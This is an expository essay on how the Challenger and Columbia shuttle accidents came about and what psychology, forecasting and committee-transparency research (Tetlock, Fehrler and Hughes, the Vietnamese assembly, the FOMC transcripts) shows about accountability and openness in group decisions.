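At 31°F, p is 0.82, which means damage to about five of the six rings. At 60°F it is 0.14, which means damage to less than one. For damage to destroy a shuttle, the gas must also get past the secondary ring. The three statisticians estimated the chances of the remaining steps to failure and put the probability of catastrophic failure at no less than 13% at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F.

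These figures are very uncertain. No shuttle had flown with joints colder than 53°F, so the curve extends 22 degrees beyond the data, and the estimates for the later steps are based on few cases of gas passing a primary ring. Even at 36°F, the 95% confidence interval runs from one damaged ring to all six. The comparison between the two temperatures is more reliable than either figure, and it suggests that waiting for warmer weather would have removed most of the danger.

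Hindsight makes the right analysis look more obvious than it was. The statisticians knew which part had failed, whereas NASA had to worry about hundreds of parts that could destroy a shuttle. But the Thiokol engineers had already identified the part and the cause, and the table uses only records that NASA and Thiokol had. NASA and Thiokol could have known that every cold flight had damage, even if they could not have known that the chance of disaster was 13%. If that estimate is about right, the same decision would have ended safely 87 times in 100, and many people would have remembered Boisjoly's warning as a false alarm.

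### Who had to prove what

Contractors normally had to show NASA that their equipment was ready to fly. Lund told the Commission that on 27 January Thiokol's staff were instead looking for proof that the motor would fail. He did not notice the change until several days later.

The change mattered because the evidence was inconclusive, which would normally have kept the shuttle on the ground but that night became a reason to launch. The engineers could hardly have met the new standard even with perfect information, since a motor with a 13% chance of failing will probably work. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, made a similar point to Boisjoly, noting that five of Challenger's joints had not failed.

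Mulloy had some evidence on his side. In two tests at 30°F, a ring had sealed before the gap would have opened, although the tests used a special rig instead of a real joint. Nobody can prove that a rocket is completely safe, so a rule that let any doubt stop a launch would ground every shuttle. But Thiokol was asking only to stay within the range of temperatures in which shuttles had already flown.

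The same thing happened the next morning over ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told Aldrich it could not assure him the launch was safe, because nobody knew where the ice would go when the engines started. NASA's engineers calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter, and Aldrich went ahead. The ice did not cause the accident. The Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous, but criticised NASA for apparently expecting a contractor to prove a launch unsafe.

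Managers may have found it easier to demand such proof because they thought accidents were extremely unlikely. In an appendix to the Commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the very low ones from management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman noted that about 1 in 25 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, and thought that great care might reduce this to a little under 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, much closer to the engineers' estimate.

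NASA had largely given up calculating such probabilities during the Apollo programme, when the results were alarming. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying that "statistics don't count for anything".

### Schedule pressure and the slow acceptance of damage

The Commission devoted a chapter of its report to "Pressures on the System". NASA had promised cheap, frequent flights and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990, but it managed only nine in 1985. Challenger's launch had already slipped several times. At Thiokol, Boisjoly had warned his managers in July 1985 that NASA might give the company's contract to a competitor if they did not fix the seals. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice, at Marshall's urging, to please a major customer.

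In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan offered another explanation, which she called the normalisation of deviance. Engineers find something the design does not allow, study it and conclude that the risk is acceptable. The next flight succeeds, and they then judge later warning signs against the one they accepted. Each step can follow the rules and seem reasonable to the people taking it. The table shows how this happened with the O-rings.

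| Flight | What engineers found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first flight | The design allowed no damage to the rings | – |
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | The next flight's readiness review did not discuss it |
| February 1984 | Erosion of two primary rings | Thiokol predicted at most 0.090 inches of erosion and said a ring could seal after losing 0.095 |
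| January 1985 | Gas had passed the primary ring between segments | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A nozzle's primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and gas had eroded the secondary | Mulloy imposed a formal restriction on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |

Feynman objected to treating the uneroded rubber in the O-rings as a safety margin. If a bridge is supposed to carry a load without cracking, and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three. The crack shows that the engineers do not understand the bridge. He compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, because each successful flight made the next one look less risky.

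Pressure on managers in January 1986 cannot explain why people had been accepting the damage since 1981, in routine reviews as well as on the eve of launches. The engineers who later objected had accepted it too, and Boisjoly told the Commission that he had been comfortable flying under normal conditions. NASA had also called off the launch on 27 January because of crosswinds, so its managers could accept a delay when an established rule required one. Vaughan began by suspecting that managers had knowingly broken the rules, but concluded that they had mostly followed them.

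Other evidence supports the Commission. In March 1983 NASA waived its requirement for a reliable backup seal less than a week before a flight. Aldrich and a colleague said NASA did this so that the flight could go ahead, though the official who signed the waiver denied it. Not everyone came to see the damage as normal. Marshall's own engineers had called the design "completely unacceptable" in 1979. In October 1985 Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, wrote "HELP!" at the start of a report on the slow progress of repairs.

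Vaughan's account better explains why the engineers' evidence did not impress Marshall's managers, who had heard about damaged rings for years and had always gone on to fly safely. But the wish to satisfy NASA is a more convincing explanation of why four Thiokol managers changed their minds in half an hour, with no new evidence about the cold. Vaughan also thought pressure mattered. She argued that NASA's staff had become so used to tight budgets and schedules that working within them seemed a normal part of engineering.

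### What kind of openness could have helped

The most direct remedy, telling the officials who controlled the launch, might not have prevented it. Thomas told the Commission that he would have stopped the launch if he had known of the 53°F recommendation, but he said this after seven people had died, so it is weak evidence of what he would have done the night before. Aldrich did hear Rockwell's doubts about the ice and launched anyway. NASA headquarters had also received a detailed history of the damage in August 1985, along with advice that it was safe to keep flying. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which reviewed the Commission's work in 1986, blamed years of poor technical decisions more than poor communication.

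Incomplete reports to senior managers also mattered. Lucas heard that Thiokol had resolved a concern, but not that nearly all its engineers opposed the launch. NASA's problem-tracking system had a similar flaw. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to list the O-ring problem as closed, although nobody had fixed it. The engineer who drafted the request explained that he had been asked to write it. Marshall's managers rejected the request, but staff mistakenly marked the problem as closed five days before the launch, so Challenger's reviews included no warning about it.

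Outsiders had noticed the weakness years earlier. In 1979 an O-ring manufacturer told visiting Marshall engineers that the design required the ring to do more than it was made for, and suggested a different type of seal. A review committee recommended further tests in 1980, and NASA replied that those it had done or planned were enough. NASA did not need the agreement of the manufacturer or the committee to fly.

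By August 1985, a reviewer with complete records and the power to stop flights could have made a difference. The three coldest of the 18 inspected flights had all suffered damage between segments, while only two of the other 15 had. The chance of that happening by luck was about 1 in 80. That would have justified a temperature limit while Thiokol tested cold joints, and five months remained for the tests. An outsider brought in on the night before the launch would have had only a few hours to understand the charts.

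Publicity would probably have helped least that evening. The launch already had a large audience because the crew included a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, and television reporters had been mocking the delays. Viewers didn't know about the damaged rubber seals. If NASA had published its inspection results after each flight, viewers might have understood the reason for waiting. The astronauts would also have learned about the damage. John Young, who headed their office, called the seal "the secret seal" because nobody he knew had heard of the problem.

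### The faults that returned with Columbia

After the accident, NASA redesigned the joint, adding a third O-ring and heaters, and created a new safety office at headquarters. The boosters never caused another disaster. Boisjoly argued in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk* that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol had adequately changed how it thought about risk.

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that the design requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam, yet foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which pictures existed. NASA had come to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. After a large piece struck a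 booster in October 2002, NASA launched two more shuttles, the second of them Columbia, before it had finished investigating.

The day after Columbia's launch, engineers saw on film that foam had struck the wing, and they wanted pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. Managers did not pursue the requests, partly because nobody could show that the pictures were necessary. The Board observed that engineers again had to prove that something was unsafe, and this time they could not get the pictures that might have proved it. A computer model predicted serious damage, but its users discounted the result. The model had been tested on pieces of foam hundreds of times smaller than the one that hit the wing.

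Schedule pressure had returned as well. NASA had set 19 February 2004 as the date for completing the core of the International Space Station, and some managers had a screensaver that counted down to it. The safety staff who might have objected still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding. Most of the managers from 1986 had left by 2003, which makes it harder to blame either accident on a few individuals. This supports Vaughan's view that the problem lay in how the organisation worked. The Board asked her to help compare the two accidents.

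The Board also published an email that NASA engineer Rodney Rocha wrote during the flight. He called the decision not to seek pictures wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", and recalled NASA's safety posters urging people to speak up. He showed the email to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to bypass his superiors.

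## Experiments on answering to an audience

On the night before the Challenger launch, Allan McDonald had a future board of inquiry in mind, while Thiokol's managers in Utah were answering to a customer whose wishes they already knew. Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify one's views to others "accountability". In experiments, accountability has sometimes made people think harder and sometimes made them tell their audience what it wanted to hear.

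### Three ways to prepare for an audience

In 1985 the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed a model to explain these conflicting results. It assumes that people avoid mental effort when they can. If they know what the audience thinks and have not yet taken a position, they adopt the audience's view because that is easiest. If they don't know what the audience thinks, they have to imagine what a critic might say, so they criticise their own reasoning. If they have already taken a position, changing it would make them look weak, so they put their effort into defending it.

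*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested the model on 325 people. Participants gave their opinions on four disputed issues, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some believed that their answers were confidential. The others expected to justify their answers to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of this second group were told nothing about that person's politics, and the rest were told that the person was consistently liberal or consistently conservative.

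Half the participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before marking their opinion on a scale, and the other half marked their opinion first. The researchers scored the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who saw only one side of an issue scored 1, and someone who recognised two sides without relating them scored 3. The table gives the average complexity scores and how liberal the opinions were, also on a scale from 1 to 7.

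| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, opinion first | Liberalism, thoughts first | Liberalism, opinion first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

The results supported all three predictions. Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those with an audience whose views were unknown showed the most complex thinking, while those with a liberal or conservative audience shifted their opinions towards that audience's views. Among people who gave their opinion first, having an audience made thinking simpler. Giving an opinion first did not have this effect by itself, since the thinking of people with no audience was about equally complex in either order.

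One result did not fit the model. If people adopted the audience's view out of effortless habit, those who gave their opinion immediately should have done so too, but their opinions hardly moved. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that participants with time to think tried to see the issue as their future partner would, and were partly persuaded. This kind of conformity is hard to detect because the person may sincerely hold the new view.

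The experiment also shows a limit of pre-decisional accountability, a commonly recommended practice in which people know, before committing to a view, that they will have to explain it. Every participant with an audience knew this in advance, including those whose thinking became simpler. The early warning did not help people who had to take a position before they had thought about it.

The experiment asked about political opinions with no right answer, so it measured how people reasoned, not whether they were correct. Even the best group averaged only about 2 out of 7, which is halfway between seeing one side and seeing two. An audience also made people more nervous, and an official already under strain might react to that differently from a volunteer.

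### Which errors an audience corrects

A decade later, *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. It concluded that accountability reliably encourages careful, self-critical thinking only under narrow conditions. People must learn that they will be held accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know the audience's views. They should also believe that the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, cares how they reached their judgment and has a legitimate reason to ask.

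Accountability works best on errors that come from not paying enough attention. In earlier experiments by Tetlock, people who expected to have to justify their views relied less on first impressions and were less overconfident. Accountability does little for errors that come from not knowing a rule, such as how to combine two probabilities, because trying harder does not teach people the rule.

Answering to an audience can also make some errors worse. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list experiments in which accountable people put more into a failing project, gave weight to nearly irrelevant details, or avoided options merely because the odds were unknown. In one 1979 experiment, decision-makers were most likely to keep funding a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. A sceptical audience therefore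 doesn't guarantee self-criticism when people are already committed and afraid.

Some mistakes remain however hard people think. Tetlock and Mellers imagine intelligence analysts who must decide which countries are secretly building nuclear weapons. Some innocent countries behave suspiciously and some guilty ones do not, so the analysts will sometimes be wrong. Pressure from superiors may change only how much evidence the analysts want before raising the alarm. If they are punished for missing threats, for example, they will raise more false alarms. Holding people accountable can therefore change which mistakes they make without reducing the total number.

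Research since 1999 has not settled whether accountability improves judgment. The most common finding is that accountable people take longer to decide, which does not mean they decide better. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues still described the question as a matter of debate.

### Different audiences in the same room

People at the same meeting may have different audiences in mind. In an experiment reported in *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies first gave their own opinions of 12 advertisements. They then received market research and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Some expected to have to justify their predictions.

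When they expected to justify themselves, staff who worked in research or managed clients' accounts, whose bosses tended to favour numbers and analysis, gave the market research more weight, while creative staff, whose bosses valued empathy and personal judgment, gave it less. Accountability also made people more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate.

Asking everyone at such a meeting to justify their views could drive the departments further apart. Something similar could happen when engineers answer to other engineers and managers answer to a customer. However, the staff did consider the quality of the evidence. When the market research was a poor guide to what consumers would like, accountable staff rightly relied more on their own judgment.

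### Answering for the method or for the result

Process accountability means answering for how one reached a decision, and outcome accountability means answering for how it turned out. If a manager skips a useful test and the machine works anyway, the manager has to explain the skipped test under process accountability but has nothing to explain under outcome accountability.

Most psychologists have preferred to hold people accountable for how they decide rather than for outcomes, because outcomes depend partly on luck. People who fear blame for bad luck may stay close to the consensus or defend a failing forecast. They may also manipulate the measure. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only when earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for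 services, at a cost to the company. Warnings are also hard to judge by outcomes, because if people act on a good warning and prevent the disaster, the warning looks mistaken.

But process accountability can become a formality. People learn to look rigorous, and reviewers who share their assumptions approve their work. Outcome accountability gives a lone dissenter some protection, because the dissenter can eventually be proved right.

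Chang and colleagues compared the two in a ten-month forecasting tournament with 1,850 participants, most of them highly educated. One of the 137 questions was whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Participants gave probabilities, wrote justifications and could update their forecasts at any time. Some worked alone and others in teams.

Everyone in the main comparison received the same training in forecasting. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to be held accountable for accuracy, for method, or for both equally. Half of the method score was based on behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. For the other half, outside forecasters rated how useful the participants' written justifications were and how well they applied the training.

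The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. For each possible answer, they squared the difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if it happened, 0 if it did not), then added up the squares. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that happens scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 2, and a forecaster who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

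| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often reading a justification led someone to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Method | 0.330 | 10.6% |

When each group's forecasts were averaged, the group that answered for accuracy did best, and its lead over the method group grew during the tournament. Among individual forecasters, the difference was small and appeared only on later questions. The method group wrote more persuasive justifications. When readers changed their forecasts in response to any group's justifications, the forecasts became more accurate 85% of the time.

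A separate comparison suggests that some accountability is better than none. Forecasters who were accountable to nobody scored 0.411, while a similar group held accountable for accuracy scored 0.282, though Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were not well matched. The unaccountable group also received no feedback, so its members had less chance to learn from their mistakes.

Feedback may also explain part of the main result. People who answered for accuracy received an accuracy score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. The method group learned what had happened but did not receive detailed accuracy scores until the end. Forecasters can learn a great deal from such scores over 137 questions. A group deciding whether to launch an unfamiliar machine may see only one outcome, and in the earlier example of the untested project, that outcome would make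 a careless manager look good 19 times in 20. Answering for the method makes more sense for such a decision, even though it came last in the tournament.

### A committee that wants to look clever

People who expect to be observed may prepare better (the discipline effect), but they may also hide their ignorance. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes (2016) studied committees whose members care only about seeming well informed.

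In one experiment, 132 students in Zurich played 20 rounds in changing groups of three. Two members of each group formed a committee and the third was an observer. The committee had to guess whether a computer had chosen a blue jar, with 11 blue balls and 9 red, or a red jar with the numbers reversed. Each committee member saw one ball. A member had a 25% chance of being well informed, in which case the ball always matched the jar's color. Otherwise the ball was drawn at random from the jar and matched its color 55% of the time.

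The members first told each other which colour they had seen, then chatted for 90 seconds and voted. The committee chose red only if both members voted for it, so blue was the default. After learning the true colour, the observer estimated the chance that a member was well informed. The member's pay depended entirely on that estimate, so a correct group decision earned the members nothing directly.

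In some sessions the observer saw only the committee's decision. In others the observer also saw each member's vote, and in a third set, both the votes and the whole conversation. The table shows how often committees chose the wrong colour.

| What the observer saw | Errors when the jar was blue | Errors when the jar was red | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision only | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
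| The decision and votes | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| Everything | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

The results for secret committees are close to what honest discussion would produce. If either member is well informed and says so, the committee can follow that member. It should go wrong only when both are poorly informed (0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of the time) and they then pick the wrong colour (45% of those cases), an error rate of about 25%.

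When the observer could see everything, poorly informed members had a reason to hide their ignorance by not changing sides, since a well-informed member never would. If both members always vote for the colour they saw, each is right with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.66. The committee correctly chooses red only if both are right, which happens 44% of the time, so the predicted error rate for a red jar is 56%, not far from the 51% observed.

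The conversations show how information was lost. In secret committees, 92% of members said how well informed they were, and almost none lied. When the observer was watching, about half did not say, and 51% of those who claimed to be well informed were lying. When a poorly informed member's partner claimed to be well informed and reported the other colour, the member always switched in secret, but switched only about 47% of the time when the observer saw everything.

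Publishing only the votes did nearly as much damage, although in theory it might have done none. In those sessions, 19% of well-informed members lied about the colour they had seen. They lost nothing if their partner voted wrongly, and could look better by comparison. An organisation that publishes named votes but keeps the discussion private may therefore discourage people from sharing what they know.

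Errors rose overall from 27.0% to 33.3%, a small increase compared with the uncertainty in the two figures. The evidence is clearer that openness made committees stick to the default, which improved their decisions only when the default was right and made them worse when it was wrong.

This could matter a great deal for a dangerous technology. Suppose the untested project from the earlier example, which gains 100 or loses 1,000, is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Suppose also that a committee must be unanimous to depart from the default, and makes mistakes at the rates in the table. If the default is to wait, moving from secret deliberation to having an observer see everything would reduce the average loss from mistakes from 154 to 104. If the default is to go ahead, the same change would raise the average loss from 143 to 261.

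The numbers are only an illustration, because real committee members usually care whether they are right. The jar game also could not show the discipline effect, because nobody could learn more by preparing. The Federal Reserve, whose transcripts became public, is a better test of that effect.

### Putting Vietnamese delegates online

In *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012) tested openness in a real legislature, the National Assembly of Vietnam, a one-party state. Delegates can question ministers twice a year, but most stay silent. Malesky and his colleagues argued that these sessions let delegates bring problems to the leaders' attention without threatening the regime, but that criticism would embarrass the leaders more and be more dangerous for the delegates if the public could easily follow it.

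The researchers worked with VietnamNet, a leading online newspaper, which created web pages for 144 randomly chosen delegates. A control group of 318 had none. During the mid-2010 session, the newspaper posted each chosen delegate's speeches and questions, along with a scorecard that compared the delegate with others. It also wrote to tell the chosen delegates that many people were following their pages. Transcripts were already public, but in files of 200 pages or more, so the experiment tested the effect of making public information easy to find.

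On average, the web pages had no detectable effect on how many questions delegates asked or how critical the questions were. Some delegates spoke more and others less. Malesky and colleagues then looked at provinces with more internet subscriptions, where more people could read the pages. At a subscription rate of about 8%, the level in Vietnam's two largest cities, delegates with pages asked fewer questions and criticised ministers less than the control group did.

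The web pages may also have harmed careers. In the 2011 election, delegates with pages were 10% less likely to be re-elected. The researchers attribute this mainly to the leadership, which renominated them less often or put them in districts that were harder to win. They found no sign that voters had responded to the pages.

In *Sunshine works*, Anderson (2013) disputes this reading. By his account, the same results predict a positive but statistically insignificant effect in the settings where more than 80% of delegates work. Internet access itself was associated with more critical speech, and the two groups of delegates differed before the experiment began. For example, 64% of the delegates with pages were men, compared with 74% of the control group.

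The absence of an average effect is the firmest result, because the researchers chose at random which delegates got a page. The claim that openness silenced delegates from provinces with more internet access is plausible but much less certain, because that access was not randomly assigned and Vietnam's big cities differ from the countryside in many other ways.

Still, how much power the audience has over a speaker probably matters. Malesky and colleagues cite a pilot experiment in Uganda in which members of parliament became 50% more likely to take part in later sessions after researchers began publishing scorecards on them. Uganda holds competitive elections, so voters could reward an active member, whereas a Vietnamese delegate depended more on party leaders, who might not welcome active participation.

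### When to open a deliberation, and to whom

These results suggest telling a group at the start that it will have to explain its reasoning, then giving it time to study the evidence before anyone takes a position. A company that announces a launch date and then invites scrutiny does the opposite, and its staff are likely to defend the date. No experiment has tested this approach on a real decision about a new technology, but it is consistent with the finding that groups solve hidden profiles more often when they discuss the facts before stating their preferences.

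The best audience would be expert, interested in accuracy and unable to damage anyone's career. The group should also be unable to guess what answer the audience wants. This last condition is hard to meet, because a customer waiting for delivery wants a yes and a safety reviewer may have a reputation for saying no. A panel whose members are known to disagree might come closer, since no single answer would please all of them. Researchers would need to test whether such a panel works as well as an audience whose views are unknown.

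A group could also publish its evidence and reasons without names, which would let outsiders check the argument and make it easier for members to admit ignorance or change sides. Fehrler and Hughes did not test this, because their observers saw either only the decision or what individuals had done. Even without names, colleagues in a small group would often guess who had said what.

According to Malesky and colleagues, citizens in most countries cannot ask for the working papers behind a public decision until the government has carried it out. The delay protects frank advice, but it also prevents the public from correcting a mistake in time. Showing the technical evidence early to a few independent experts, and publishing the rest later, would protect some of that frankness and still allow some mistakes to be corrected in time.

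How much candour is worth giving up depends on what outsiders know. The O-ring manufacturer's advice to NASA in 1979 was useful whether or not anyone felt watched. None of these experiments measured the benefit of such advice, because the audiences could judge the people deciding but could not give them facts they lacked. In the forecasting tournament, the outside forecasters who read the justifications could improve their own forecasts but could not tell the writers what they had overlooked.

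## The Federal Reserve after its transcripts became public

The officials who set US interest rates spend weeks preparing for each meeting, unlike the players of the jar game. Transcripts of their meetings cover years when most of them thought their words were private and years when they knew the public would eventually read them.

### The copies in the archive

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) has 19 members: the seven governors of the Federal Reserve in Washington and the presidents of its 12 regional banks. Twelve members vote at any one time. The committee meets eight times a year. Alan Greenspan chaired it from 1987 to early 2006.

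From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed that staff then erased the tapes. Staff did record over them, but they first typed out the discussion almost word for word and kept a copy. In 1993 Henry Gonzalez, a long-standing critic of the Fed who chaired the House Banking Committee, was pressing it to be more open. Most members learned about the copies that October, while Greenspan was preparing to testify before Gonzalez's committee. Todd (2016) writes in *A Corollary of Accountability*, a history for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, that some governors had probably known for years and that some who had not seem to have felt betrayed.

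Greenspan opposed publication. He told the House committee that members tested new ideas on each other, rejected many of them and often changed their minds. He said they could not do this if they had to worry that their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" would soon be public. He expected the record to become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Kennedy had made a similar argument about the missile crisis, when secrecy let his advisers change sides.

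Gonzalez wanted the Fed to release a videotape of each meeting after as little as 60 days. The Fed instead agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later the new ones, after five years. Several members thought three years would be enough. According to Todd, the Fed chose five mainly because Greenspan and others thought it was the longest delay the Justice Department would defend against a Freedom of Information Act request. The Fed releases a whole year of transcripts at once, so readers wait up to six years.

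Economists call this a natural experiment because an outside event changed the rules without warning. The committee's decision to publish did not depend on how well its debates were going, and before October 1993 most members had no reason to speak with future readers in mind. But the evidence comes from one committee and one date, and nobody randomly assigned members to speak in public or in private. The economy and the membership also changed in those years, and after 1993 staff began lightly editing speakers' words in the transcripts to make them easier to follow.

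### Why future readers might matter

Five-year-old remarks are of little use to markets, so a member's main reason to care about the transcripts is reputation. Economists say people have "career concerns" when their future jobs or standing depend on how able outsiders think they are.

Career concerns can produce the discipline effect. Outsiders have to infer a member's ability from the record. They learn little from a vote, but in a transcript they can see whether the member had studied the figures. A member who expects people to read the transcript therefore has more to gain from studying the figures.

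Newer members should respond more strongly. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, base this prediction on a model by the economist Bengt Holmström. In its simplest form, the weight that outsiders give to a new piece of evidence about somebody is

weight = r / (k + r)

where r is how informative the new evidence is and k is how much outsiders already know. Suppose that r is 1 for a published vote and 4 for a transcript. For a newcomer with a k of 4, the weight rises from 20% to 50% when transcripts become public. For a veteran with a k of 36, it rises only from about 3% to 10%. A veteran's reputation already rests on years of evidence, so one good or bad meeting hardly changes it.

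The conformity effect comes from the same wish to look competent. A member may doubt the chairman's proposal but be unsure of her own judgment. If she objects alone and is wrong, readers of the transcripts will notice her mistake, but if she agrees and the whole committee is wrong, she shares the blame. The effect should also be stronger in newer members, because each statement affects their reputations more and they have had less chance to learn how good their judgment is. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, remarked that a young president with a family to feed tends to be milder in opposing the governors.

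People who know how good their judgment is may exaggerate their disagreement to look clever or confident, so the theory does not always predict conformity. Only the transcripts can show which tendency was stronger on the FOMC.

### Open disagreement with Greenspan

In the policy discussion, Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members gave their views, and the committee then voted. Members objected aloud more often than they voted no. To measure the dissent that didn't show up in the votes, Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, read the transcripts of meetings from 1989 to 1997 and coded whether each member's remarks agreed with Greenspan's proposal.

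After 1993 members became less likely to disagree aloud. Meade and Stasavage still found this after allowing for the state of the economy and the Fed's inflation forecasts. Formal votes did not change, as one would expect if the transcripts were the cause, because the Fed had published the votes throughout. Members also became less likely to object in discussion and then vote in favour, as one would expect if they did not want readers to see them contradict themselves.

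The last result suggests that the committee may have lost information about its members' objections. When a member objects and then votes yes, the objection doesn't change the count, but colleagues still hear it and can use it at the next meeting. If the member keeps quiet to look consistent, colleagues don't learn of the objection.

According to the political scientists Gardner and Woolley, the fall in disagreement was small, and disagreement with Greenspan was already rare. They add that new members with more moderate views joined during the period, and that Greenspan may have worked harder to get agreement. Hansen and colleagues instead estimated dissent from the subjects that members raised, and found no significant change in the committee's average after 1993. The claim that publication made the whole committee less willing to dissent therefore rests largely on one way of measuring dissent.

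### What newer members said

Hansen and colleagues wanted to measure what members talked about without choosing keywords in advance. A keyword such as "growth" can mislead, because it could refer to growth in the economy or in wages. So they used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together.

The model treats a topic as a list of words, each with a probability, and treats what somebody says as a mixture of topics. The chance that any given word in a speech is, for example, "price" is

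P("price") = sum over all topics of (topic's share of the speech × probability of "price" in that topic)

Suppose 70% of a speech is about inflation and 30% about trade. If "price" makes up 4% of the words in the inflation topic and 1% in the trade topic, it should make up about 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 1% = 3.1% of the speech. The computer works backwards from the actual words to find topics, and their shares of each speech, that fit those words. Hansen and colleagues set the number of topics at 40 and labelled them only afterwards. They then used Meade's record of spoken dissent to find which topics best predicted whether a member would disagree with Greenspan.

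They analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members described the state of the economy, usually from material they had prepared, and Greenspan said little. In the second, he proposed a policy and the others had to react. Better preparation should show up mainly in the economic discussion, and conformity mainly in the policy discussion, where members had Greenspan's proposal to conform to.

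A simple comparison of the four years before and after November 1993 shows that the average member spoke 30% more words in the policy discussion after that date, but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members also used 53% more numbers in the economic discussion and 45% more in the policy discussion. These changes roughly match Greenspan's prediction of longer prepared speeches and less conversation.

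However, recessions, new economic ideas or the lighter editing of transcripts could have caused some of these changes. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with experienced ones. Suppose newer members go from using 8 numbers per meeting to 14, while experienced members go from 8 to 10. Anything that affects everyone equally could explain the shared increase of 2. The extra 4 must come from something that affected newer members more, as publication should under the theory.

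Experience here means years spent working in the Fed, including years before joining the committee. The table shows how a newer member's behaviour changed after 1993 compared with that of a colleague with 20 more years of experience. The percentages are relative to the average before 1993, and "unclear" means the difference could easily be due to chance.

| Behaviour | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
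|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Time spent on data | +24% | Unclear |
| Separate statements | Unclear | −34% |
| Questions asked | Unclear | −52% |
| Concentration on a few policy topics | Unclear | +9% |
| Similarity to the committee's average topics | −1% to −7% | 0% to +6%, clear on one measure of three |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% |

In the economic discussion, newer members cited more data and raised subjects that their colleagues were not discussing. In the policy discussion, they spoke up less often, kept to fewer subjects and were less likely to sound like dissenters. They seem to have prepared more, but to have challenged less once Greenspan had taken a position. Similarly, people in the accountability experiments thought more critically when they did not know their audience's view. But the person whose view mattered on the FOMC was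 Greenspan, who was in the room, while the public would not read the transcripts until years later.

Hansen and colleagues tested their method by repeating the comparison with a false date, October 1990, when nothing relevant had happened. They found almost no statistically significant differences, which supports the method. But newer members' use of numbers in the economic discussion rose by an estimated 47.5%, about as much as after the real change. The researchers attributed this to chance because the estimate was very imprecise and the time newer members spent on data moved in the opposite direction. Even so, the result weakens some of the main evidence for the discipline effect. The rise in agreement after the real change was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers used 70 topics instead of 40, although it was similar in size.

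Another possible problem is that Greenspan used to visit the other governors privately before meetings, so some of the real debate may have happened off the transcript. He did not visit the regional presidents this way. When Hansen and colleagues left out every governor except Greenspan, the main results became stronger, which suggests that the private visits did not produce them.

### The influence score

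To find out whether better preparation added more information to meetings than conformity removed, Hansen and colleagues measured whether newer members became more influential. They reasoned that other members will take up a member's subjects if that member has something useful to say.

They first compared what each member talked about with what every other member talked about later, either in the policy discussion of the same meeting or at the next meeting. If a new member talks a lot about unemployment in March and her colleagues do so at the following meeting, her influence score rises, and it rises more if those colleagues are themselves influential. Google's original method of ranking web pages similarly gave more weight to links from pages that many others linked to.

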